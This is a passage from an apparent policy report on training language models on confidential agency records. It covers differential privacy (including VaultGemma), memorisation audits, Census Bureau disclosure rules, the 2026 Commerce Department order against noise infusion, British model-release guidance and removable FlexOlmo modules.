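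For case notes, the agency would have to identify every person the text refers to, including people described only as "the claimant's brother". Ponomareva and colleagues say that perfect labels of whom a text refers to essentially never exist. They add that small errors do limited harm. For example, someone with two accounts under a guarantee of ε = 1 per account has ε = 2. If five relatives' files all mention one person's illness, the ε for that person is five times the per-file value.

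A census form describes a whole household, so the household is a safer unit of privacy than the person. If the guarantee covers only one person's answers, the rest of the form may still reveal much about that person, such as their address and probable ethnicity. In a business survey, a firm with 200 shops may send 200 replies, and a guarantee for each reply would do little to hide the firm's total sales.

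The larger the unit that differential privacy protects, the fewer units there are to train on. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. An agency with two million claimants has more than enough, even if it groups them into households. A model trained to protect each of a few thousand hospitals as a whole would probably be useless.

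### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. At the time it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 rounds on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

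The privacy guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a long document or several short ones. Some documents appeared in the training text up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Under the general rule for groups, the guarantee for a person mentioned in one such document could weaken to ε = 14 or more. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. They say that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to users. A government agency can usually match its records to individuals.

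Google ran the standard 50-token memorisation test on about a million samples of training text and found no exact or near matches. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on harder cases, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, which has about twice as many weights and the same training mixture. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Nobody outside Google can confirm that these passages were in its training data, but the result is what one would expect from a guarantee for single sequences. Details that recur across one claimant's letters would be at similar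 risk.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details using common first names, and 2 of its 200 answers matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since they did not compare VaultGemma with a model that had never trained on those people's details.

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3, Google's model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The report also compares it with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, from 2019:

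| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair for science and general knowledge, but it overstates VaultGemma's performance on the HellaSwag benchmark, where GPT-2 did clearly better.

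### How much data private training needs

Google planned VaultGemma using formulas from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). McKenna's team trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, then estimated the best model for a given amount of data, privacy and computing power. They found that the result depends mainly on the model's size, the number of training rounds and the ratio of noise to batch size.

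The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model for the same computing budget. For 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the recommended size is about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. More computing power also eventually stops helping: with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, improvement levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model with 114 million weights. To improve the model further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee.

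McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with a billion weights could take data from a billion people, even at ε ≈ 10. Perhaps only the governments of India and China have records on that many people, so most agencies will have to fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained on public text. The privacy guarantee then covers only the agency's own files. That is enough to meet the agency's legal duties towards those files, but the pretrained model may already have memorised something about Ortiz from the web. The scaling laws do not cover fine-tuning, so an agency cannot use them to predict how well its model will perform.

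### Private models and false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy often make up something false instead of just leaving out rare facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512-token sequences as the unit of privacy. They then asked it to write articles on given topics and used another language model to measure the share of its claims that the real articles supported. They ran the same check on Google's models without further training.

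| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma | 43.2% | 39.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added only four or five points, and private fine-tuning lost most of that gain. At ε = 8 on AI articles, it lost all of it. The difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning at ε = 16 on AI articles could be chance. Human readers found a larger effect. In the better articles on AI, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

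The noise seems to spread the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. An agency could easily miss this, because private models often did as well as or better than non-private ones on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

Ramesh and colleagues also taught the much smaller GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or less, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the training data. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, so it does not set a general threshold. But it suggests that an agency should not expect a model trained with differential privacy to learn the details of any individual case, since the privacy guarantee is meant to prevent this.

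This is a reason for Ortiz's agency not to use a private model alone to draft decision letters. Ortiz's letter needs the correct earnings figure, and a model that has not learned it may invent one. The agency could privately fine-tune a model on the style and structure of its letters, then have software look up the facts in the case database. The privacy guarantee would not cover those look-ups, so the agency would have to control them with ordinary access rules.

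### Synthetic records

If an agency uses a model trained with differential privacy to write synthetic case files, those files have the same privacy guarantee as the model, however many it produces. Ponomareva and colleagues report that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when there are enough data and computing power. For tables, the most successful methods are still older ones that add noise to selected counts and build records to match the noisy counts, so an agency with mostly tabular files may not need a language model.

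Synthetic files are usually harder to make accurate than a model for one task because they have to serve purposes that nobody has thought of yet. Ponomareva and colleagues count it as a major advantage that people can share such files and analyse them without limit and with no further loss of privacy. This conflicts with purpose limitation, because the files reveal little about each person but can be used for anything. Ponomareva and colleagues do recommend tracking where synthetic data go, and an agency could use such a system to enforce a purpose limit.

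### Errors in the software

The guarantee holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. Wang and colleagues found a mistake in a harmless-looking step, in which most programs divide the noisy sum of the gradients by the number of records. The standard proof covers the noisy sum but not this division.

For example, suppose every batch contains all the files, and there are either 1,000 or 1,001, depending on whether Ortiz's is included. Dividing by 1,001 makes the noise about 0.1% smaller. Nobody could notice that in a single weight, but an attacker who knew all the gradients, as the definition allows, could subtract them and measure the noise across the whole model. With 10 million weights, the measurement would be accurate to about 0.02%, enough to tell whether Ortiz's file was there. If the agency instead divided by a number it had chosen without looking at the files, the division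 would reveal nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. Earlier audits missed this because they left out the division. The tests used small image datasets and an attacker who sees the update from a single round of training. An agency that releases only the final weights gives an attacker less information, but it cannot claim the standard ε is proven if its software has this flaw.

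An auditor can check a claimed guarantee by training repeatedly with and without one record and running a membership test on the results. Rearranging the first limit on the true positive rate gives the smallest ε consistent with what the auditor finds:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

If an audit's test reliably detects that a record was in the training data 3% of the time, with a 0.1% false positive rate, ε must be at least ln(30) ≈ 3.4, so a claim of ε = 2 is false. Passing the audit is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because a better test might have detected the record more often. Audits also require a lot of computation, because measuring very low error rates takes many runs.

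In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. The guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the mathematics. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. Differential privacy cannot guarantee this, because any ε above zero allows some leakage. An agency buying such software should ask for ε, δ, the number of releases, the results of an audit and the unit of privacy, without which the other figures mean very little.

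### What the guarantee does for the law

A small ε for each person, achieved with audited software, is the best evidence an agency can offer that its model reveals no individual. It bears directly on whether data are in identifiable form under CIPSEA, on the census law's ban on publications that identify a respondent, and on the EDPB's test for an anonymous model. VaultGemma's guarantee would not be enough for case files, because it protects individual sequences, and the same claimant appears in many.

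Differential privacy does not make unauthorised training lawful. The software has to process Ortiz's whole file to calculate a gradient, and it clips the gradient and adds noise only afterwards.

The guarantee also does not stop the fraud department from using the model to rank people, since private training can preserve a pattern that thousands of files share. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) cites research finding that differential privacy does not fully match the expectations of the people whose text developers use, partly because those expectations depend on where the information ends up. Ortiz expected the answers to be used to decide a claim, and no value of ε can represent that expectation.

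Training with differential privacy also makes it harder to prove that an agency used a single record. It does much less to hide the use of a whole file, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the group grows, and for two million people it is too weak to be useful.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes differential privacy as analysing a population without disclosing information about any individual, which is close to CIPSEA's definition of a statistical purpose. Defenders of private training therefore have a serious argument that if a model would be nearly the same without any one person's file, the agency has used the files only as statistics, as the statute permits.

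The argument works well for a model that sorts job descriptions into occupation codes. For a model that ranks people, it depends first on how small ε is. *S* can be the set of models that would put Ortiz on the list for investigation, given the details the fraud department enters. If training without Ortiz's file produces such a model with probability 1%, training with the file can produce one with probability up to 7.4% when ε = 2, but only up to 1.1% when ε = 0.1. An agency that claims its model barely depends on anyone needs an ε much closer to 0.1 than to 2.

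Even then, the reply covers only how the agency trained the model, not how the agency uses it. An agency that uses the model to choose whom to investigate is making decisions about individuals, however little each person's data contributed to the weights. If a court accepted the reply in full, an agency could turn any confidential survey into an enforcement tool by adding enough noise during training. That would be hard to reconcile with a duty to use the answers exclusively for statistics.

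## What statistical agencies' release rules would require of a model

Statistical agencies have to decide which results drawn from confidential answers they can release. They wrote their rules for tables and regressions, but an official asked to release a trained model would have little other guidance. In the United States, a June 2026 order also bars the Census Bureau from adding noise to what it publishes, which may stop it from releasing a model trained with differential privacy.

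### Four ways to protect a table

Suppose an agency plans to publish this table of disability claimants in Dana Ortiz's village:

| Age | Back injury | Other condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40–64 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 65 and over | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 21 | 40 | 61 |

Ortiz is the only claimant under 40, so a neighbour who knows that can read off the back injury.

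Suppression withholds values. Hiding only the first row would fail, because a reader could subtract the other rows from the total (21 − 14 − 6 = 1). The agency has to hide values in a second row too, which statisticians call complementary suppression:

| Age | Back injury | Other condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | withheld | withheld | 1 |
| 40–64 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 65 and over | withheld | withheld | 22 |
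| Total | 21 | 40 | 61 |

The neighbour can now work out only that the number of back injuries under 40 is 0 or 1.

Coarsening reduces detail, for example by rounding or by merging groups. With two age groups instead of three, Ortiz is one of 39 people:

| Age | Back injury | Other condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| 65 and over | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 21 | 40 | 61 |

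Record swapping exchanges similar records between places before the agency makes its tables. Here the agency swaps Ortiz with a claimant under 40 from the next village who has a different condition:

| Claimants under 40 | Back injury | Other condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's village, before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ortiz's village, after | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next village, before | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Next village, after | 3 | 4 | 7 |

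Swapping leaves the number of claimants in each village and the combined figures for both villages correct. But the agency has to keep the swapping rate secret, so analysts cannot allow for the errors that swapping causes.

Noise infusion adds random changes to the numbers:

| Age | Back injury | Other condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 40–64 | 13 | 24 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 6 | 18 | 24 |
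| Total | 21 | 43 | 64 |

Every figure here might be slightly wrong. In return, the agency can publish the full detail and tell analysts how large the errors are likely to be.

### TopDown and the 2020 census

The Census Bureau used swapping for the 2010 census. For 2020 it switched to differentially private noise, mainly because of its experiment in reconstructing the 2010 records. Its TopDown algorithm produced the population counts that states use to redraw voting districts, in five steps:

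1. Count the people with each combination of characteristics. The redistricting file has 2,016 combinations of housing type, age (adult or child), Hispanic origin and race. The software counts them for the nation, and again at each smaller level down to the census block.
2. Divide the total privacy budget, epsilon, among the levels and among the tables at each level. A table with a larger share gets less noise.
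3. Add a random whole number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, to each count.
4. Find the whole numbers, none below zero, that best fit the noisy national counts. Then find state counts that add up to the national ones, county counts that add up to the state ones, and so on down to blocks.
5. Write out one artificial record for each person in the final block counts, and make the published tables from those records.

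The Bureau left a few numbers exact, including each state's total population and the number of homes in each block.

In June 2021 the Bureau announced a total epsilon of 19.61 for this file, made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Later products from the same census used more. At ε = 17.14, one person's answers can make an outcome up to 28 million times as likely, so the standard limit on membership inference restricts nothing. Bell-shaped noise allows a tighter calculation. The Bureau also stated the budget for people in a second unit, as ρ = 2.56, and from that figure the highest true positive rate at 1% false positives is about

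Φ(√(2 × 2.56) − 2.33) ≈ 47%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. This limit applies to an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and is trying to tell apart two possible versions of one person's. It is real protection, but much weaker than the phrase "differentially private" suggests.

The epsilon is that high because of a dispute about accuracy. In April 2021 the Bureau published trial data with an epsilon of 10.3 for people. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard used the data to simulate redistricting, and found that the noise made it impossible to draw districts that met the usual legal standard for equal population and caused racially mixed areas to be undercounted. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the method. The Bureau raised epsilon before publishing the real data, and still advised users to combine blocks rather than rely on any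 single one.

Some of the errors came from step 4, because a rule against negative counts tends to push very small counts up and large ones down. The Bureau later released the noisy counts from step 3, so researchers can avoid that bias.

The Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm would be a poor template for a language model. The Bureau knew which tables it would publish, so it could give most of the privacy-loss budget to the ones that mattered for redistricting. A developer training a general-purpose assistant can't divide the budget this way because it doesn't know in advance what the model will output.

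### The research-centre handbook applied to a model

Outside researchers can analyse the Census Bureau's confidential records in secure research environments called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The Bureau's handbook *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) covers what they may take out. Version 4.0, from September 2023, appears to be the latest, and *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), which the Bureau issued in February, still refers researchers to the methods handbook. Staff must review everything before it leaves, even notes and computer programs, as the Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) also states.

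Many of the rules protect small groups. Each cell in a table must describe at least three people or firms. If the figures use tax data, the minimum is 20 for most areas smaller than a state. Researchers normally may not report a true median, because it is usually somebody's actual value. Instead, they report the average of at least 11 values around the middle.

The rules on volume matter most for a model. The Bureau counts a figure and its margin of error, such as a regression coefficient and its standard error, as one estimate. Trained staff may approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample, counted across all of a project's requests. Anything more goes to the Disclosure Review Board, as does any request with more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in the sample. The Bureau gives reconstruction attacks as the reason for these limits.

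For the whole US population, the ratio allows 330 million ÷ 30 = 11 million estimates before the board has to be involved. A model with one billion weights has about 90 times as many numbers. Smaller collections of records make the gap wider:

| Model | People in the records | Estimates allowed at 30 to 1 | Weights | Weights ÷ estimates allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-billion-weight model, US population | 330 million | 11 million | 1 billion | 91 |
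| Foresight, the NHS model | 57 million | 1.9 million | 243 million | 128 |
| Adapter trained on Ortiz's agency's files | 2 million | 67,000 | 20 million | 300 |
| Seven-billion-weight model fully retrained on the same files | 2 million | 67,000 | 7 billion | 105,000 |

All four would also exceed the limit of 5,000 weights. A model small enough for staff to approve would have at most 5,000 weights and at least 30 people in its training data for each weight, so it would be about the size of an ordinary regression.

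Requests that exceed a limit go to the board for review, but the Bureau tells researchers that this "does not imply a request will be rejected". The Bureau is less tolerant of researchers who split up their requests to stay under the limits.

Treating each weight as an estimate is only an analogy. It has some basis, because software also fits regression coefficients to confidential records by reducing an error, and the Bureau counts every coefficient a researcher releases. But an attacker can turn a published count into an equation about known people, and can't learn anything from a single weight on its own. Most weights in a fine-tuned model also get nearly all of their value from public text.

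Comparing amounts of information is fairer than comparing counts of numbers. A figure with four significant digits carries about 13 bits (log₂ 9,000), so 11 million estimates carry about 144 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits. By this measure, the model still exceeds the limit by a factor of 25.

By the same arithmetic, one of the Bureau's standard protections, which requires researchers to round coefficients to four significant digits, would not limit memorisation. Developers often store weights with only two or three significant digits, and the models still work well. Weights rounded to four digits can hold far more information than a model uses for memorisation.

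Other rules would carry over better, including the Bureau's rule on implicit samples. A researcher who reports the same result for a group and for part of that group also reveals something about the people left over. The Bureau calls those people an implicit sample, which must pass the same checks as the samples the researcher reports. Suppose an agency releases a model, then retrains it without two people who objected and releases the new version. Those two people form an implicit sample smaller than the minimum of three, and anyone with both versions can compare the two models.

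For business data, the Bureau also checks whether one firm dominates a figure. Its rule is

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁

where *X* is the total, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest firms' values, and *p* is a secret percentage. Say that three firms have sales of $900,000, $80,000 and $20,000, and that *p* is 10. The left side is $20,000 and the right side is $90,000, so the Bureau would withhold the total. Otherwise the second firm could subtract its own sales from the $1 million total and estimate its rival's at $920,000, which is only 2% too high. A model has no published total, but the same check could show whether most of its training text came from one firm.

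The 2026 handbook goes further than most discussion of models in two ways. It states, "Even revealing that an entity is in the data is a disclosure". A successful membership inference attack would therefore be a disclosure even if the model never reproduced a word of anyone's record. The handbook also states that the Bureau will not release results outside the scope of the approved project. Officials enforce this purpose limit at the point of release. It would stop a researcher approved to study wages from taking out a model that scores benefit claimants. But it would not control what people did with an approved model afterwards, because the Bureau expects researchers to publish what it releases.

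### The Commerce Department's order

The Commerce Department's Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, issued on 4 June 2026, covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) disseminate. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely ruin the product. Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product". By its own terms, the order does not override any statute, so the duty of confidentiality in census law still applies in full.

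The order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective, but it does not explain what is wrong with noise. Officials gave their reasons later in public remarks, according to North Carolina OSBM (2026), a state budget office that publishes guidance for data users. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that Bureau officials said at a panel in August that the department wanted to maintain public trust and that noise changes statistics in ways that are difficult to explain to users. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson had also cited public confidence. The concern has some merit, since a town clerk who knows that 14 people live on a block will doubt an official table that gives 17, even after a careful explanation of epsilon.

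Critics reply that agencies would still have to trade privacy against usable data, but without noise as a tool. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both, and argues that noise often gives more accurate results than rounding. Small places have the most to lose. In Kansas, for example, agencies may have to merge or withhold figures for the 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 residents. The privacy researcher Desfontaines makes the same point about trade-offs in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. John Abowd told NPR that the detailed data for redistricting would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarsened version unusable.

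Critics also object to the procedure. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. The Bureau's own handbook supports the critics on substance. In it, the Bureau told researchers in 2023 that the older methods "are no longer sufficient" against attackers with enough knowledge and computing power. Those methods include coarsening and suppression, which are now the only ones the Bureau may use for its new products.

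An agency can protect people very well under the order if it coarsens its data enough, so the critics' weakest claim is that the order necessarily means less privacy. Loss of detail is more likely. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials have conceded that some data will become impossible to publish.

On 17 August the Census Bureau explained in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* how it would apply the order. It counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so it has given up its 2010 method as well as its 2020 one. The order applies to new products that Bureau staff or contractors make from confidential data. Products already published are unaffected, and staff may still use internal files that already contain noise if they add no more.

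The guidance also exempts work that the Bureau does not disseminate. An outside researcher's report from a research data centre may use other methods, with a disclaimer that the views are the researcher's own. Conference presentations, journal articles and working papers by the Bureau's employees may also use other methods. Oddly, for areas with fewer people than the least populous state, the research-centre handbook often *requires* researchers to add noise, while the Bureau's staff are not allowed to add any to an official table for the same area.

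The order soon disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey. On 4 August the Bureau said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 results while it assessed the order's impact, according to the Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to protest. The results came out on 29 October, the first from the survey under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). They were a fairly easy test, because the main one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people (Census Bureau, 2026, notice to journalists). The five-year results will be a harder test because they describe much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027.

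The survey will not complete its move to the new methods until 2029. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census, as NPR notes, though by then much of the preparation will be over. Mather (2026), in *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census*, reports that the Bureau has removed several pages about disclosure avoidance from its website and reposted some of the material.

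### Whether the order forbids private training

The order defines noise infusion as "modifying a dataset by adding random values", or noise, to some of its entries. Training with differential privacy does not clearly fit that definition, because the software leaves every record unchanged and adds noise to the gradients it calculates. A lawyer for the Bureau could argue that this does not modify a dataset.

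This argument would also exempt TopDown, which adds noise to counts that software has calculated from census forms and does not alter the forms themselves. Stopping that practice was the main point of the order. If a table of counts is a dataset with entries, it is hard to say why a list of gradients is not. The Bureau's guidance is also broader than the order's definition, since it bars synthetic data even if the software that generates them adds no random numbers to real entries. The Bureau would therefore probably have to treat private training as noise infusion, though neither the order nor the guidance mentions models.

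Ordinary training also uses randomness, to set the starting weights and shuffle the records, but not to protect anyone's privacy. The order's definition covers only disclosure avoidance methods, so it does not cover this randomness. Perversely, the Bureau could therefore publish a model trained in the ordinary way but not one whose training used randomness to protect privacy.

The order may not cover every model, because it applies to "statistical products" that the Bureau disseminates and does not define the term. A model used inside the Bureau to sort job descriptions into occupation codes is not disseminated, so staff could train it with as much noise as they liked. An outside researcher could train a private model in a research data centre and ask to release it under the exemption, though it would still have to go before the board. The order does not bind most agencies that hold benefit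 or tax files, because they are outside the Commerce Department.

If the Bureau wanted to publish a model under the order, it would have to coarsen or suppress the training data instead. Both methods guarantee that the model cannot reveal a detail removed from all its training data, except by inference or a lucky guess. If an agency rounds Ortiz's earnings of $1,840 to $2,000 in every document before training, no attack on the weights will recover the exact figure. But the agency has to find every place where the figure appears, including a sentence in a case note or a letter that quotes the form.

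Coarsening does not stop the model from memorising the coarsened record. Suppose the agency keeps only 20 bands of earnings, 10 bands of age, 50 types of condition, whether there is a lodger, and the county. With about 3,000 counties, that allows

20 × 10 × 50 × 2 × 3,000 = 60 million combinations

for two million claimants. Many of them would still be the only person with their combination, and a model that had memorised Ortiz's would reveal the back injury and the lodger. The 2010 census tables grouped most ages into bands too, and this did not prevent the Bureau from reconstructing people's records.

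Suppression has similar gaps. An agency could remove the diagnosis from every file, but a model might infer it from the drugs and specialists that remain, just as a reader can recover a hidden cell from the totals. The agency could instead remove the most unusual claimants' entire files. That would protect those people, unless other files mention them, but other claimants would then stand out. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed the images most exposed to membership inference from an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. They found that images that had been safe became exposed.

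Neither method gives a numerical limit, like epsilon, on what an attacker can learn about a person, so the agency would still have to test the finished model for leaks. The agency could skip this test only if it trained the model solely on tables that had already passed review for publication, because the model could then reveal nothing that the tables did not. Training this way would comply with the order and with the confidentiality rules in census law. The model could answer questions about official statistics quite well, but it could not learn how to write a decision letter.

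### British guidance written for trained models

British secure research environments have faced the question more directly, because health researchers keep asking to take trained models out of them. The GRAIMATTER project, which brought together computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and members of the public, produced DARE UK's 2022 recommendations on disclosure control. It started from the problem that staff who check outputs cannot read a model the way they read a table.

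Some models fail because they contain records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so the file a researcher wants to take out contains those patients' records. A support vector machine, another common type of model, stores some of its training records. For other models, GRAIMATTER recommended that researchers choose safer settings before training and that staff attack the finished model before releasing it.

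SACRO-ML is free software for doing this. It runs membership inference attacks, including a version of the likelihood-ratio test, and checks whether an attacker who knows most of a record could use the model to fill in the rest. It also has "structural" tests, which apply the rules for tables and regressions to a model. One test groups together all the people for whom the model gives exactly the same prediction, and flags any group that is too small, as an official would flag a small cell. Another calculates the residual degrees of freedom:

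number of training records − number of fitted weights

British output checkers commonly want a regression to have at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. If Ortiz's agency trained an adapter with 20 million weights on two million files, counting files as observations and weights as coefficients would give minus 18 million. The adapter would therefore fail this test as well as the Census Bureau's ratio, although British statisticians devised their rule independently. The same objection applies to both tests, that large models do not use each weight as a regression uses a coefficient.

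The newest British guidance, the 2026 RELEASE-AI framework, sets out 28 statements for trained models. None of the British guidance is legally binding, so each research environment decides how much risk to accept.

The Census Bureau's volume limits would send almost every language model to the review board, but would not help the board distinguish a model that had memorised thousands of files from one that had memorised none. The attacks used in the British approach can often distinguish the two, but the results depend on the skill of whoever runs them, and the standard tools are better suited to small models that predict one outcome than to chatbots that can produce any text. A sensible board would use the American limits to decide which models to examine closely, and British-style attacks to examine them. It would also ask for the epsilon per person if the developer had used differential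 privacy. Its ability to approve the model might then depend on who had trained it, since the June order binds the Bureau but exempts visiting researchers.

### Decisions in other countries

Other national statistical offices have not followed the Commerce Department in banning noise. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics combined record swapping with small random changes to the counts in its tables. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also makes small random changes to census tables. Statistics Canada rounds census counts up or down at random to a multiple of five. That method is hard to classify under the American order, which prefers rounding but forbids adding random values to counts, because random rounding does both.

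No statistical agency appears to have published a numerical limit for releasing the weights of a language model trained on confidential records, or to have said whether weights count as a statistical output. Until one does, officials will have to decide requests to release weights case by case, and a cautious official will probably refuse.

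## Controls on a model after training, and deletion

Even if an agency never releases a model, its own staff can use the model for a new purpose. If the agency hands over the weights, the recipient can copy them in minutes.

### Keeping the model on the agency's computers

The simplest precaution is to keep the weights in a secure research environment or similar facility and let people use the model only by sending it queries. NHS England kept Foresight in such a facility, which prevented copying but did not settle whether the training was allowed.

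Software can log the user, time, stated purpose, case number and answer for each query. An inspector can compare this log with the office's other work. If an office decided 1,200 claims in a week but sent the model 40,000 queries, most of the queries were not for decision letters. Reading queries one by one is less useful, because a clerk who wants to rank people by suspected fraud can ask for what looks like an ordinary assessment of each file. A stronger control is a narrow interface that accepts only a claim number and returns only a draft letter. This makes ranking people difficult, but the agency also loses the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

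Hosting also fails if users can collect enough of the model's answers. A fraud department could have the model score 100,000 claimants, then train its own model to predict those scores from the same claimant data. The host would still hold the original weights, but the department would have a model that ranks people almost as well. The host should therefore limit the number of queries and review requests for large batches of scores as carefully as requests for the weights.

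The agency that runs the facility can also approve a new purpose itself, or stop keeping logs. In the United States, the inspector general is the obvious outsider to check on the agency. But the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a plan for rewriting the Privacy Act, notes that President Trump fired seventeen inspectors general within days of returning to office. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, wants an oversight body that answers to Congress and automatically receives logs and notices of data leaving agency systems, which would make it harder for an agency to hide misuse. The logs would need protection too, since a query about Dana Ortiz's back injury is itself a record about Ortiz.

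### Modules that the host can switch off

An agency has less to control if restricted records never affect the weights that everyone shares. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a language model built from separately trained modules, which its host can remove one at a time. The design works in four steps:

1. The developers train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text, and give each data owner a copy.
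2. Each owner adds a module, which starts as a copy of part of the public model, and trains only the module on its own data. The public weights stay fixed, so every module learns to work with the same model.
3. The owners send back their modules and keep their data. The developers join the modules into one large model.
4. For each token, a component called the router scores the modules and picks the best few. The model combines their outputs:

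*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of module *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share the router gives to that module. To switch a module off, the host deletes it and the row of numbers the router uses to score it.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The complete model, with 37 billion weights, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. That is a 24% improvement over the public model, well short of the 41% in the paper's summary, and about half of the gain came from mathematics and code. In a smaller test with four collections, keeping the data apart lowered the score modestly. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model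 trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computing power.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. They say that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data, because no other module trained on it. This holds for the basic design, but not quite for the version that scored 52.4, in which they also tuned the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's private data. The tuning adjusted the router's rows for all the modules together, so a faint trace of one owner's data could remain in the other rows after that owner's module is removed. The version without this tuning scored 51.3, so an agency that needed complete removal would lose about one point.

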